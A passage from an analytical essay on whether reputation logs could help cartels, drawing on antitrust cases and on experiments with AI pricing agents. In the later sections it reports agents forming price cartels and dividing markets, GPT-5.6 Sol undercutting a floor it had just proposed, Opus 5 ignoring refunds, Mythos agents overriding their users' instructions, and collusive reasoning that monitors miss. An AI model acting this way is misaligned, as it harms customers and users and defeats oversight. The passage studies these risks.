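One of the disputes Richman examines involves an unlawful agreement, though none involves a panel enforcing a price-fixing pledge. In 1949, more than 80% of the club's members were refugees from the Low Countries or relatives of victims there. Its board condemned any member who manufactured in Germany or dealt in German goods, and resolved to post offenders' names on the bulletin board.

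The US Department of Justice sued the club and a smaller exchange in 1952, in *United States v. Diamond Center*. The department alleged that their members had agreed not to deal with the German diamond industry and to expel or discipline anyone who did. It also alleged that a dealer expelled from either exchange would lose access to every exchange in the world federation. The club replied that the boycott expressed its members' horror at genocide and had made no material difference to trade. In 1953 it stopped contesting the charge and added a by-law against restraints of trade. The fine was $250, according to a history of the club by a later chairman.

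So a system built to support honest trade did serve an unlawful agreement at least once. It is hard to tell how much the threat of public shaming mattered, because most members had their own strong reasons to avoid German stones. Members also knew why a name was on the board. If the notice had shown only a name and the word "default", a dealer with no opinion about German goods might have taken the offender for a thief.

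*Rapaport v. Diamond Dealers Club* is closer to a case of punishing a price cutter. Martin Rapaport, a member of the club, began publishing a weekly list of diamond prices in 1978. People throughout the industry subscribed, although many dealers complained that his prices were too low. A religious court ordered him to stop and threatened to excommunicate him, and he received death threats. Lawyers for unnamed dealers then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate him for price fixing. The FTC found no evidence of a conspiracy and closed the case in June 1982.

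That month, Rapaport publicly criticised diamond investment firms, many of them run by prominent club members. The board expelled him under a by-law against any statement or conduct that, in its "sole judgment", reflected badly on a member's integrity. He sued for $55 million and readmission. In 1984 the FTC began investigating whether the club was obstructing information about diamond prices. The club settled and took Rapaport back in early 1986, and he became a director later that year.

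Rapaport had not broken a promise. His newsletter made it harder to overcharge buyers, and the board had used against him a power meant to protect members' reputations. Lisa Bernstein, a legal scholar who has studied the diamond trade, concludes from his return that the industry's norms work only when they capture information that the market values. Richman finds the case less reassuring, and Rapaport's return did take a lawsuit, a federal investigation and more than three years. But dealers who found his list useful could at least see what the board was punishing him for.

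The third dispute, *Stettner v. Twersky*, was about who decides whether someone broke a promise. Brett Stettner, a jeweller from Texas, left a 25.4-carat diamond worth at least $1.5 million with Boruch Twersky, a club member who was to help him get advice on cutting it. When Stettner asked for it back, Twersky said he was holding it as collateral for about $200,000 worth of other diamonds. Stettner said he had received less than $82,000 worth on credit and had seen no invoice for $200,000 until he sued.

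Twersky argued that only the club's arbitrators could hear the case, because Stettner had signed an agreement saying so as a visitor. One of Twersky's witnesses was the club's chairman, who had a separate quarrel with Stettner. A New York court kept the case and in 2006 ordered Twersky to return the diamond.

Bias can also destroy a record's value. Richman quotes a trade newsletter saying that some dealers believe an Israeli panel will always decide against a New Yorker, and a New York panel against an Israeli. One industry observer told him that members were resigning to avoid the club's arbitration, and he reports that dealers had begun to rely more on banks and state courts. No cartel was involved, but a rival mill that reports on whether a pledge was kept could be just as partial as the panels were said to be. If a cartel filled a record with false breach marks, buyers might likewise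 learn to ignore it.

### Three lists that reached the Supreme Court

In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1914), the lumber retailers called their list of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers an "official report". The lower court's opinion, *United States v. Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Ass'n*, describes years of friction over these sales and says that retailers adopted the report "to check this competition". As at the diamond club, no rule required members to stop buying from the wholesalers on the list.

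The Supreme Court condemned the report anyway. A retailer may stop dealing with a wholesaler for any reason, but not by agreement with other retailers. The Court said that conspiracies can seldom be proved by direct testimony, and that it could infer one from what the retailers had done.

Some associations shared their lists more widely. *United States v. Hollis* (1917) reproduces the by-laws of a lumber retailers' association that mailed its members the names of wholesalers and manufacturers who refused to comply with its rules. The association could also exchange its "black list" for those of other associations with members in its territory. A wholesaler who defied the retailers in one town could therefore lose customers in another, much as a diamond dealer who defaults in New York loses business in Antwerp.

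These lists recorded sales rather than broken promises. The list in *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), a U.S. Supreme Court case, was more like a performance log because it dealt with buyers who abused their contracts. Builders often arranged to buy the cement for a particular job at a fixed price, and they could do so with several manufacturers at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bridge needs 1,000 barrels of cement and the builder has contracts with three manufacturers at $2 a barrel. If the price rises to $3, the builder can order 1,000 barrels from each, use 1,000 and resell the other 2,000 for a profit of $2,000. The manufacturers do not owe him the extra cement, but none of them can tell from its own books that he is ordering too much.

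The cement manufacturers' association investigated builders and, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, told its members which ones were buying more cement than a job required and which were late with their payments. A manufacturer could then refuse the surplus order. The Supreme Court allowed this as a way to prevent fraud. Richman points out that the usual consequence was the loss of one contract, whereas a diamond dealer whose picture goes up on the diamond club's wall can lose his career.

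The dress manufacturers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) had a far more elaborate system for enforcing their boycott of shops that sold copies. They registered their designs with the guild, which inspected stores using "shoppers" and set up tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. The guild also audited members' books and fined members who broke its rules. Syverson, in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission*, puts the members' share of the relevant parts of the market at between 38% and 60%, so a boycotted shop lost a large part of its supply.

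The Court unanimously condemned the boycott, but the guild's rules for its own members may be more relevant to a comparison with a cartel. According to a Michigan Law Review note, *Trade Restraints*, the guild limited members' retail advertising and discounts. A limit on discounts is close to a price-fixing pledge, and the guild's audits and fines presumably helped enforce it. This is probably the closest of the three cases to a private body policing an unlawful promise among competitors. But the guild evidently did not rely on reputation alone, since it paid inspectors and collected fines.

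In all three cases, the people expected to act on the information knew what the target had done. None of them tests whether outsiders will punish a price cutter when they can't see the reason, which is the main thing a content-blind log would add. The diamond club comes closest because its announcements give so little detail, but its arbitrators have examined the promise on everyone else's behalf.

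### Refusing to join a price cutter's deals

Rivals can also punish each other by withholding ordinary cooperation. *Not from Concentrate* (Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, 2023) studies industries in which firms compete for customers and then work together to serve them. When a company first sells shares to the public, for example, investment banks compete to lead the sale. The winner then forms a syndicate, passing part of the work to banks it has just beaten. If a bank wins by charging less than the usual fee, the others can refuse to join its syndicate.

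An invented example shows why this might work better than a price war. An army orders 300 sacks of flour from one of three mills. Each mill can grind 100 sacks at $6 a sack, but any more require night shifts and cost $12 each. The mills take turns winning the order at an agreed price of $10 a sack. The winner grinds 100 sacks and buys 100 from each of the other mills at $8 a sack. It makes a profit of $800, and the others make $200 each.

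Suppose a mill wins an order out of turn by offering $9. If its rivals still supply it, it earns $500 instead of the $200 it would have earned by waiting. If they refuse, it must grind the other 200 sacks itself at a loss of $3 each, and it loses $300 overall. Because its rivals can punish it on the same order it won by cheating, the threat deters even a mill that cares nothing about the future.

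The table repeats the calculation for mills of other sizes, with enough of them to fill the order.

| Sacks each mill can grind at $6 | Waits for its turn | Cuts to $9 and rivals help | Cuts to $9 and rivals refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0 | $900 | $900 |
| 100 | $200 | $500 | −$300 |
| 60 | $120 | $420 | −$540 |

When rivals refuse to help fill an order, the smallest mills suffer most, while a mill that can fill the whole order itself is unharmed. Barry and colleagues argue that a market with many small firms can be easier to cartelise when those firms depend on their rivals, although competition authorities usually assume that such a market is harder to cartelise.

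Refusing costs the rivals money too. In the example with three mills, each gives up $200 of work, so someone has to compensate them. Barry and colleagues expect firms to reward those that shun a price cutter, and want courts to treat both the shunning and the rewards as evidence of an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.8, an extra $50 on every later order would be just enough to compensate each mill. With a content-blind log, the cartel would not have to pay these rewards, because bakeries avoid marked sellers without them.

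Barry and colleagues cite several markets with strangely uniform prices. Estate agents in the United States charged commissions of 6% for decades, even after the internet made it much easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. Between 2001 and 2016, banks in the United States charged a fee of exactly 7% on more than 96% of medium-sized share offerings, while banks elsewhere charged less and varied their fees more. Some researchers read the 7% fee as a sign of collusion, but others disagree, partly because so many banks compete for the work. Barry and colleagues say they make no causal claim about any specific market.

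The evidence is better for the NASDAQ stock exchange. In the early 1990s, more than fifty dealers traded Apple shares there, and newcomers could easily join them. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but on many stocks they almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. The Department of Justice concluded that they had colluded on prices for years. It also found that smaller dealers relied heavily on their peers, and that the industry's rules used this reliance to stop them from undercutting the others.

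Some cartels already punish cheating by withholding lawful business. A log would add little in these industries, because the firms deal with each other directly and can see who has cut a price. But the two mills that divided the north from the south have no joint work to withhold. A log would give them another way to punish cheating, by putting each mill's trade with bakeries and lenders at risk.

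### What cartels write down, and what breaks them up

Finland tolerated cartels for decades after the Second World War and kept a register of them. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2019) sorts the contract terms of 109 legal manufacturing cartels into 18 types of clause. About a third of the types were about raising profits. The rest dealt with instability, including members' temptation to cheat, the way the cartel was organised and threats from outside. Even firms that could collude openly seem to have thought carefully about how to keep their cartels stable.

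The cartels also chose different pledges in different circumstances. Broadly, large cartels agreed on prices, small ones had members specialise in different products, and firms that made uniform goods divided up the market. Flour is very uniform, so two mills might well prefer a pledge to divide territory.

A legal cartel can put its penalties in writing and appoint somebody to check the books. Secret cartels have fewer ways to enforce their agreements, although some, such as AC-Treuhand's clients, have paid for help. A log could give a secret cartel some of what the Finnish firms had in their written contracts. It is unclear how much this would help, because the Finnish firms may have honored their contracts partly because the contracts were legal.

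Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels in many industries and periods. Cheating broke up some of the cartels, but new competitors and the difficulty of adjusting the agreement when the market changed were bigger problems. The cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year or so and others survived for a decade or more.

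In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow analysed around eighty international cartels that competition authorities had caught, and distinguished those the authorities ended from those that fell apart on their own. Cartels were less likely to fall apart if they had a scheme for compensating members when sales differed from what they had agreed, and more likely to fall apart if members had retaliated against suspected cheats.

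These results don't prove that punishment is useless. Members of a failing cartel have more cheating to punish, so retaliation may result from the cartel's troubles rather than cause them. A threat that deters all cheating never has to be carried out, so it doesn't show up in the data. The cartels that authorities catch may also differ from those they miss. But the results do suggest that a cartel needs flexibility as well as the threat of punishment, and a log mostly provides the threat.

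Suppose a fire closes the southern mill for a month and its bakeries ask the northern mill for flour. Two human managers could allow the sales and settle up afterwards. An automatic check that reports every truck crossing the river would give the northern mill's agent a breach mark, even though both mills wanted the sales. To avoid this, the agents would have to foresee the problem and write an exception for fires into the pledge, or notice it quickly enough to amend the pledge.

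A log also can't do much about a newcomer that never signed the pledge. In the earlier example, a log raised the northern mill's loss from breaking the territorial pledge to 9 a period, 5 of it from the southern mill's retaliation. If a new mill opened in the north and took most of the extra profit there, that retaliation might cost the northern mill only 2 a period. Its total loss would then be 6 a period, worth 24 today, which is less than the gain of 30. The pledge would fail even if the log recorded every breach, unless the newcomer also reduced the gain from cheating to 24 or less.

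## Whether AI agents make collusive promises and keep them

A record of kept promises can help enforce a cartel only if agents would make collusive promises and would break them without the record. In several experiments, language-model agents that could talk while they competed soon proposed price floors to each other. There is much less evidence on whether they keep to those floors.

### Price floors by the third round

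*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested thirteen models from 2025 in simulated auctions. Each game ran for eight rounds with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Sellers set asking prices and buyers set bids without seeing each other's, and a matched pair traded at the midpoint between their prices. Agents could send private messages. Their instructions were to maximise cumulative profit and didn't mention coordinating.

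All thirteen models used the messages to form cartels. A DeepSeek R1 agent with a cost of 65 proposed that no seller ask less than 66, and a Grok 4 agent suggested that sellers take turns at getting the highest bid. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and scored the evidence of illegal conduct in each game out of ten. The share of games scoring seven or more was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta.

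These percentages probably overstate how often the agents made cartel pledges. Some high scores went to deals between a seller and a buyer, who don't compete with each other. Claude Opus 4, for instance, got a nine for repeatedly arranging with a buyer to ask 40 against a bid of 64, so that they traded at 52. The instructions also described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agent less likely to consider the law.

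Anthropic's August 2026 post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes a simpler game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. One agent offered in the first round to coordinate "who covers which niches", which is an offer to divide the market.

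Without any channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. But sellers with identical costs would also reach identical prices if they competed hard, and the post doesn't give the price at which they matched. It also doesn't name the model or give the number of runs for this game.

The longest-running evidence comes from Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent manages a vending machine at the same location and tries to finish with the most money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a later version still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did.

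The next model reversed that improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of twelve runs and Opus 4.8 in four of twelve. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but its rate of coordinating emails was still more than twice as high after Andon Labs adjusted for the number of emails.

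### A floor of $2.15 and a price of $2.14

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena for a simulated year. They emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed adds that each agent knew its rivals were AI systems but not which model ran which machine.

All three paid $1.50 per bottle. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

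If every customer bought from the cheapest machine and the three machines split the customers evenly when prices matched, keeping the agreement would have earned each machine about 22 cents per customer. By charging $2.14, Sol could earn 64 cents from every customer. Sol finished the round first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, but we can't tell from these totals how much the undercutting contributed.

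Sol's behaviour is the kind of cheating that a performance log would discourage, but it is a single episode. Neither Andon Labs nor the auction study reports what share of pledges the agents kept. In the auction study, one agent complained that a rival's aggressive pricing was hurting everyone and another asked for "firmer commitment" to high asking prices, so some sellers had evidently undercut the others or were about to.

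A log might also have little effect on Sol, because a breach mark hurts a seller only if its customers or suppliers read the log. Someone buying a cold drink from a machine won't look up its record. Flour mills that need prepayment and credit have more to lose from a breach mark.

Other experiments in Anthropic's post show agents both breaking and keeping agreements. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, agents built on the same model all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their earnings. If every mill in a region broke its pledge on the same day, every mill would have a breach mark, and the bakeries could no longer punish one by ordering from another.

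By contrast, some Claude Mythos 5 agents kept their promises to each other even though no log tracked whether they did. Anthropic told three copies of the model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In several episodes, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest and use the winner's language. The losers then gave way, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions. However, the agents weren't competing for profit.

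Money seems to have mattered more in the vending game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty. An agent that reasons this way might well pay refunds if ignoring them damaged its record, and it might keep to a price floor for the same reason.

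### Whether a bad record changes what they do

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether a falling reputation makes sales agents more honest. Their agents wrote product listings and could win customers by inventing features, such as calling a jacket waterproof without evidence. Instructing the agents to be honest did little. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were still between 63% and 80%, depending on the model.

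The simulated platform could not check the listings. It saw only complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers, and used them to lower the seller's reputation by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A complaint rate below the threshold τ carries no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinise their claims less. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 0.075 and λ at about 3.6. If c is 1 and 15% of buyers complain, a reputation of 0.5 falls by 0.21, and a perfect reputation falls by about 0.35.

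Agents fabricated much less when lying lowered their reputation than when their reputation stayed high whatever they did. This difference depended on the software showing agents a short note after their score fell, with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. Stating the reputation rule in the agents' initial instructions did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

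So a record can change what language-model agents do, at least when software draws their attention to it. But Yang and colleagues studied false advertising, and their method may work less well for a cartel pledge. A seller that writes listings every day can learn from its first penalty, while the northern mill's agent makes most of its gain the first time it breaks the territorial pledge. By the time it received a note to reconsider, it would already have earned the 30. To prevent that, the mill's owner would have to warn the agent about breach marks beforehand.

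The threshold would also protect price cutters. Suppose a mill's agent has kept 212 commitments and broken three, then breaks a cartel pledge by cutting its price. Its breach rate rises to four in 216, or less than 2%. If buyers ignored breach rates below 7.5%, as this penalty ignores low complaint rates, they would not penalize the mill. But an agent with a long record could also cheat one bakery on a very large order without being penalized. Yang and colleagues report that their penalty is robust to sellers who exploit the threshold, but their sellers make many small claims rather than cheating on one large order.

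### The records that agents have today

The largest existing registry for agents would be a poor enforcement tool. Xiong and colleagues examined ERC-8004 records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and concluded that its reputation registry, as deployed, "cannot function as a trust signal". Scores from different reviewers don't measure the same thing, and few entries refer to a transaction that anyone can verify.

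Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil reviewers, accounts that appear independent but act under common control. The table shows how much of the feedback depends on them.

| Blockchain | Agents with a valid file and a working service | Reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | Rated agents with no valid feedback once Sybil entries are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
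| BNB Smart Chain | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of roughly 34,000 agents on Ethereum were inactive by June. Only 35 had more than four clients, and agents rarely rated each other. Commenters on the post pointed out that much of the agents' business may happen outside the blockchain, and OB-David accepts that Ethereum's high fees may make it unrepresentative.

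In the flour example, a breach mark must cost the northern mill at least 10 to keep it out of the south. A mark among entries like these would cost it almost nothing, so ERC-8004 probably can't enforce a cartel at present. It also can't give a bakery much reason to prepay for flour. Its developers will have to deal with fake reviews and unverified transactions before honest traders can rely on it, but fixing those problems would also make a mark for breaking a cartel pledge more damaging.

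### Agents with replaceable parts

Better records may not be enough. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity a reputation needs. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its owner can replace any of these while keeping the name. If a mill switched its agent to a different model, the 212 kept commitments would describe the behaviour of a system the mill no longer uses.

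Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a working reputation system. An agent must have a lasting identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, and have its past remembered. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from what happens to cheats. A bad reputation must hurt the agent, and a new identity must be hard to get. They believe that all eight conditions ultimately depend on having a body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied easily. They recommend constraining and monitoring agents as they act instead of punishing them afterwards.

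The argument is strongest on whether an agent's past predicts its future. If the mill often changes models, a bakery learns little from old breach marks and has less reason to avoid the mill. The argument is weaker on punishment, which can work without the agent suffering, because the mill's owner loses money when bakeries stop ordering and can change the agent's instructions. A record attached to the mill's business registration would survive any change of software, much as a haulage company keeps its reputation when it replaces its drivers.

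Cheap new identities are a bigger problem. If the northern mill can register a new agent that nobody connects with the old one, a breach mark can cost it at most R, the cost of starting again with an empty record. The territorial pledge holds if 20 + R ≥ 30, so R has to be at least 10, while a lawful promise with a gain of 6 from breaking it needs an R of only 6. An R between 6 and 10 would therefore protect the lawful promise without supporting the cartel. But a lawful promise with a gain of 12 from breaking it would fail too, and an operator can't set R very precisely.

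### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these experiments varied a performance log and measured how long a cartel lasted. Yang and colleagues varied the reputation penalty but measured false claims, and the auction and vending studies measured collusion without a log.

A direct test would need several sellers, a larger group of buyers and a private channel between the sellers. The sellers would make ordinary delivery promises to the buyers, so that they had lawful business to lose, and could promise each other anything. The experimenters would randomly assign each market to one of four conditions.

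| Log | What buyers see when a seller breaks a cartel pledge |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Content-blind | A breach mark without a reason |
| Readable | A breach mark and the text of the pledge |
| Content-blind with a not-counting rule | Nothing, because a reviewer has struck the mark |

The main measurements would be how many rounds each pledge survived, how far prices rose above the competitive level, and how many deliveries arrived as promised. If pledges lasted longer with a content-blind log than with none, the log would be helping the cartel. If they lasted longer with a content-blind log than with a readable one, that would suggest buyers were punishing price cutters without knowing it. The fourth condition would show whether a not-counting rule can remove this effect without making deliveries less reliable.

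The experimenters should vary the profit from cheating, because a log can't change behavior if the sellers would keep the pledge without it or break the pledge even with it. They should first have software report every breach correctly, then have the rival sellers do the reporting, since false or missing reports may make the log ineffective in practice.

Six or twelve runs would be too few to reliably detect a rise in surviving pledges from 40% to 60%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level would require about 97 markets in each condition.

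### High prices with nothing to punish

People who think the log matters little can accept all of this, because they base their case on the high prices that agents reach without promising anything. Agents may even be able to divide a market without an agreement, though that seems to need one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language models divided a market tacitly.

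Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. They simulated two-seller markets to test whether it mattered that the same two sellers kept meeting. In some runs, agents A and B always faced each other, as did C and D. In the others, the software randomly re-paired the four agents after each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average.

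Each agent had a small language model attached, but that model did not in practice choose the price. A Q-learning module did. Q-learning is a method of trial and error that keeps a table of how profitable each action seems in each situation. After every round the module updated one entry by the rule

new Q(s, a) = 0.85 × old Q(s, a) + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation),

where s is the situation, a is the price it tried and 0.95 is the discount factor. The design gave the table's favourite price such a large lead that the language model could never overturn it when the agent was choosing its best price.

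Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% interval: 20% to 35%). If two sellers would earn $100 each under competition and $200 each as a monopoly, keeping the same partner would add about $27 each. The effect appeared in all twenty pairs of runs, and Arslan and colleagues had registered this test before running it.

Half the runs hid the rival's prices. In the hidden-price runs that also had no message channel, an agent could not react to a price cut, so it could not punish one. Having a permanent partner still raised prices in these runs by about as much as it did overall, and the effect lasted until the end of training. When rivals' prices were visible, the effect faded during training. Arslan and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

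They suggest that the values in the two tables may rise together. When one agent happens to try a high price, its partner immediately earns more and attributes the gain to whatever price it was charging itself. If the two keep meeting, both may come to overvalue high prices without either threatening the other. About half of the predictions they drew from this explanation were right about the direction of the effect, so they treat it as a possible explanation, not an established one.

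These agents colluded without punishment, which is hard to reconcile with the view that collusion depends mainly on punishing cheats. A breach mark strengthens punishment. But the experiment can't show what promises would add, since its messages carried no useful information about prices. Its agents also learned over 8,000 rounds, whereas a flour mill would probably use a language model whose training had already covered something about pricing.

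Arslan and colleagues tested language models without a Q-learning module. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 set higher prices with a permanent partner than without one when they weren't shown the rival's price, but the effect was inconsistent when they were. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B set high prices with or without a permanent partner.

### How easily silent collusion breaks down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, let language models set prices themselves. They mostly used DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The agents could not talk to each other, and each saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand. Keppo and colleagues made some agents more patient than others by telling them to maximise profit over a longer period, and gave some agents less information about competitors' past prices.

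| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model and one Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
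| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Two identical agents thus seem close to the best case for silent collusion. Collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience, data or type of algorithm, and when there were more than three sellers. The exception was a difference in model size, where the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

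Real firms would differ in several of these ways at once, which makes silent collusion look less threatening. These differences also suggest that a log could matter most where one firm would otherwise cheat. Suppose the southern mill has a δ of 0.9 and the northern mill a δ of 0.8. Without a log, the territorial pledge holds only if both mills have a δ of at least 0.857, so the northern mill cheats. A log that records every breach lowers that threshold to 0.769, and both mills keep the pledge.

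Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of unequal data similarly, saying that an agent can't credibly threaten to respond to cheating if it can't tell whether its rival has cheated. A log entry could give it that information without revealing any prices. Results from larger groups also suggest that communication matters. Keppo and colleagues' five silent agents barely raised prices, while Anthropic's groups of three to eight agreed on price floors almost immediately when they could talk, although agreeing on a floor is easier than holding to it.

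### Testing agents before they set prices

If AI agents can collude without making promises, the certification proposed in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* becomes more attractive. It would require a firm to show in realistic simulations that its agent competes, rather than require a regulator to prove collusion.

The paper's own experiments also use DeepSeek-R1. Its agents colluded when told to maximise profit. Instructions not to collude made little difference or, according to the slides accompanying the paper, pushed prices even higher, close to the monopoly level. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions, so the result may depend on the model. A regulator could hardly rely on these instructions without testing each model.

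Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't seem to help much either. The experimenters made the model price more competitively or more collusively by adjusting its internal activity along one direction, a technique called steering. Seven language models then checked the written reasoning for signs of collusion, but the correlation between the steering and their judgments was 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero.

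The paper considers several objections, including that simulated markets leave out uncertain demand and new competitors, and that people are generally free to follow each other's prices as long as they don't agree to. It replies to the second that the law tolerates silent collusion among people partly because people find it hard to sustain, and AI agents may not. That is a good reason to study the agents, but Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that AI agents may also find collusion hard to sustain in many mixed markets.

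Certification is also difficult because, as Hu and colleagues point out, an agent's parts can be replaced. If the owner changes the instructions or the model after the test, the certificate no longer describes the agent. Steering makes this worse, because a small internal change can make a competitive agent collusive without leaving signs in its reasoning. A certificate would have to cover the exact combination of parts and lapse when the owner changed one.

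The tests would also need to include a performance log. An agent that prices competitively when it has nothing to lose by cheating might keep a cartel pledge if it would lose its good record by breaking the pledge, so a test without a log could miss the collusion.

### What a promise adds to a silent price

Experiments without promises compare silent agents with competitive ones. Measuring what a log adds would require comparing agents that make promises with a log and agents that make them without one. Agents can raise prices by 22% in silence, but a pledge might still help them, just as petrol stations that silently follow each other's prices might still gain from a cartel. A log would be redundant only if agents could already gain as much in silence as they could with pledges.

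Silent collusion can make a pledge more dependent on the log. If both agents soon settle at a high price again after the northern mill breaks its pledge, the southern mill may not start a full price war. Suppose the northern mill then loses 4 a period from retaliation instead of 5, which is worth 16 today instead of 20. Breaking the pledge still gains 30, so the breach mark now has to cost at least 14, up from 10, and a mark that costs 16 is still enough.

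The operator could then break the pledge by striking more than 12.5% of the marks for broken cartel pledges, compared with 37.5% before. If the loss from retaliation fell to 3 a period, the pledge would fail even with a perfect log, because 12 plus 16 is only 28. In either case, breaking the pledge would lower the price of flour only to whatever level the agents can hold without one.

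## Whether a screen can tell a cartel's promise from a lawful one

Screening at entry and a not-counting rule both depend on somebody recognising a cartel pledge. The two-part test described earlier bars promises between sellers of the same product about prices, output, customers, territories or bids. It works if two mills try to log "we will both charge $10". But some lawful promises use almost the same words as cartel pledges, and a careful cartel would avoid those words.

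### One sentence in four deals

Suppose a mill's agent logs the promise "we will not sell flour in the south". Whether that is lawful depends on who receives the promise and what else the parties have agreed.

| Who receives the promise | Why the mill makes it | Usual legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A rival mill | The rival stays out of the north in return | Market division, illegal in itself |
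| A wholesaler that sells the mill's flour in the south | The wholesaler wants to keep the customers it wins | Exclusive distribution, judged by its effects |
| A firm that has just bought the mill's southern business | The buyer doesn't want to lose the customers it paid for | Lawful if limited in time and area |
| A southern wholesaler that also mills its own flour | Could be any of these reasons | Depends on what the deal is for |

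The two-part test correctly rejects the promise to the rival and accepts the promise to the ordinary wholesaler. It wrongly rejects the promise to the firm that bought the southern business, because that firm now sells flour too.

The wholesaler that also mills flour is a harder case. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies had competed to sell bar exam courses in Georgia. One then gave the other an exclusive licence to use its name and materials there, in return for a share of the fees. The licensor promised to stay out of Georgia, and the licensee promised not to compete with it elsewhere. The price of a course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held that the agreement, though written as a licence, unlawfully divided the market. To recognise that from the promises, an operator would have needed to know that the two companies had been rivals.

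### Competitors who may cooperate

Two mills might build a third one together and promise not to open any others nearby for five years. A court would ask whether the joint venture is genuine and whether it needs the promise. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) describes a Swedish road-building cartel with an agreement that barred a firm from building an asphalt plant in a certain region. In a log, that agreement could look nearly identical to the mills' promise.

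A lawful collaboration can also become unlawful later. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An operator that had approved the collaboration at the start would have had to review it again. American operators also have little official guidance to follow. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, had not replaced them when it was written.

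The two-part test makes the opposite mistake with joint purchasing. It is usually lawful for small bakeries to buy flour together to get a better price. If they buy separately but promise each other to pay no more than $8 a sack, they are a buyers' cartel. The test doesn't cover what the parties pay, so it accepts both arrangements. Extending it to cover what they pay would catch the cartel, but it would also reject the buying group.

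Whether collective bargaining is lawful depends on facts that a promise may not mention. American antitrust law generally allows a trucking company's employees to agree not to drive for less than $200 a day, but it treats self-employed drivers who make the same agreement as competitors fixing a price. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled that a group of self-employed lawyers in Washington had violated antitrust law by refusing to take poor defendants' cases until the city paid them more.

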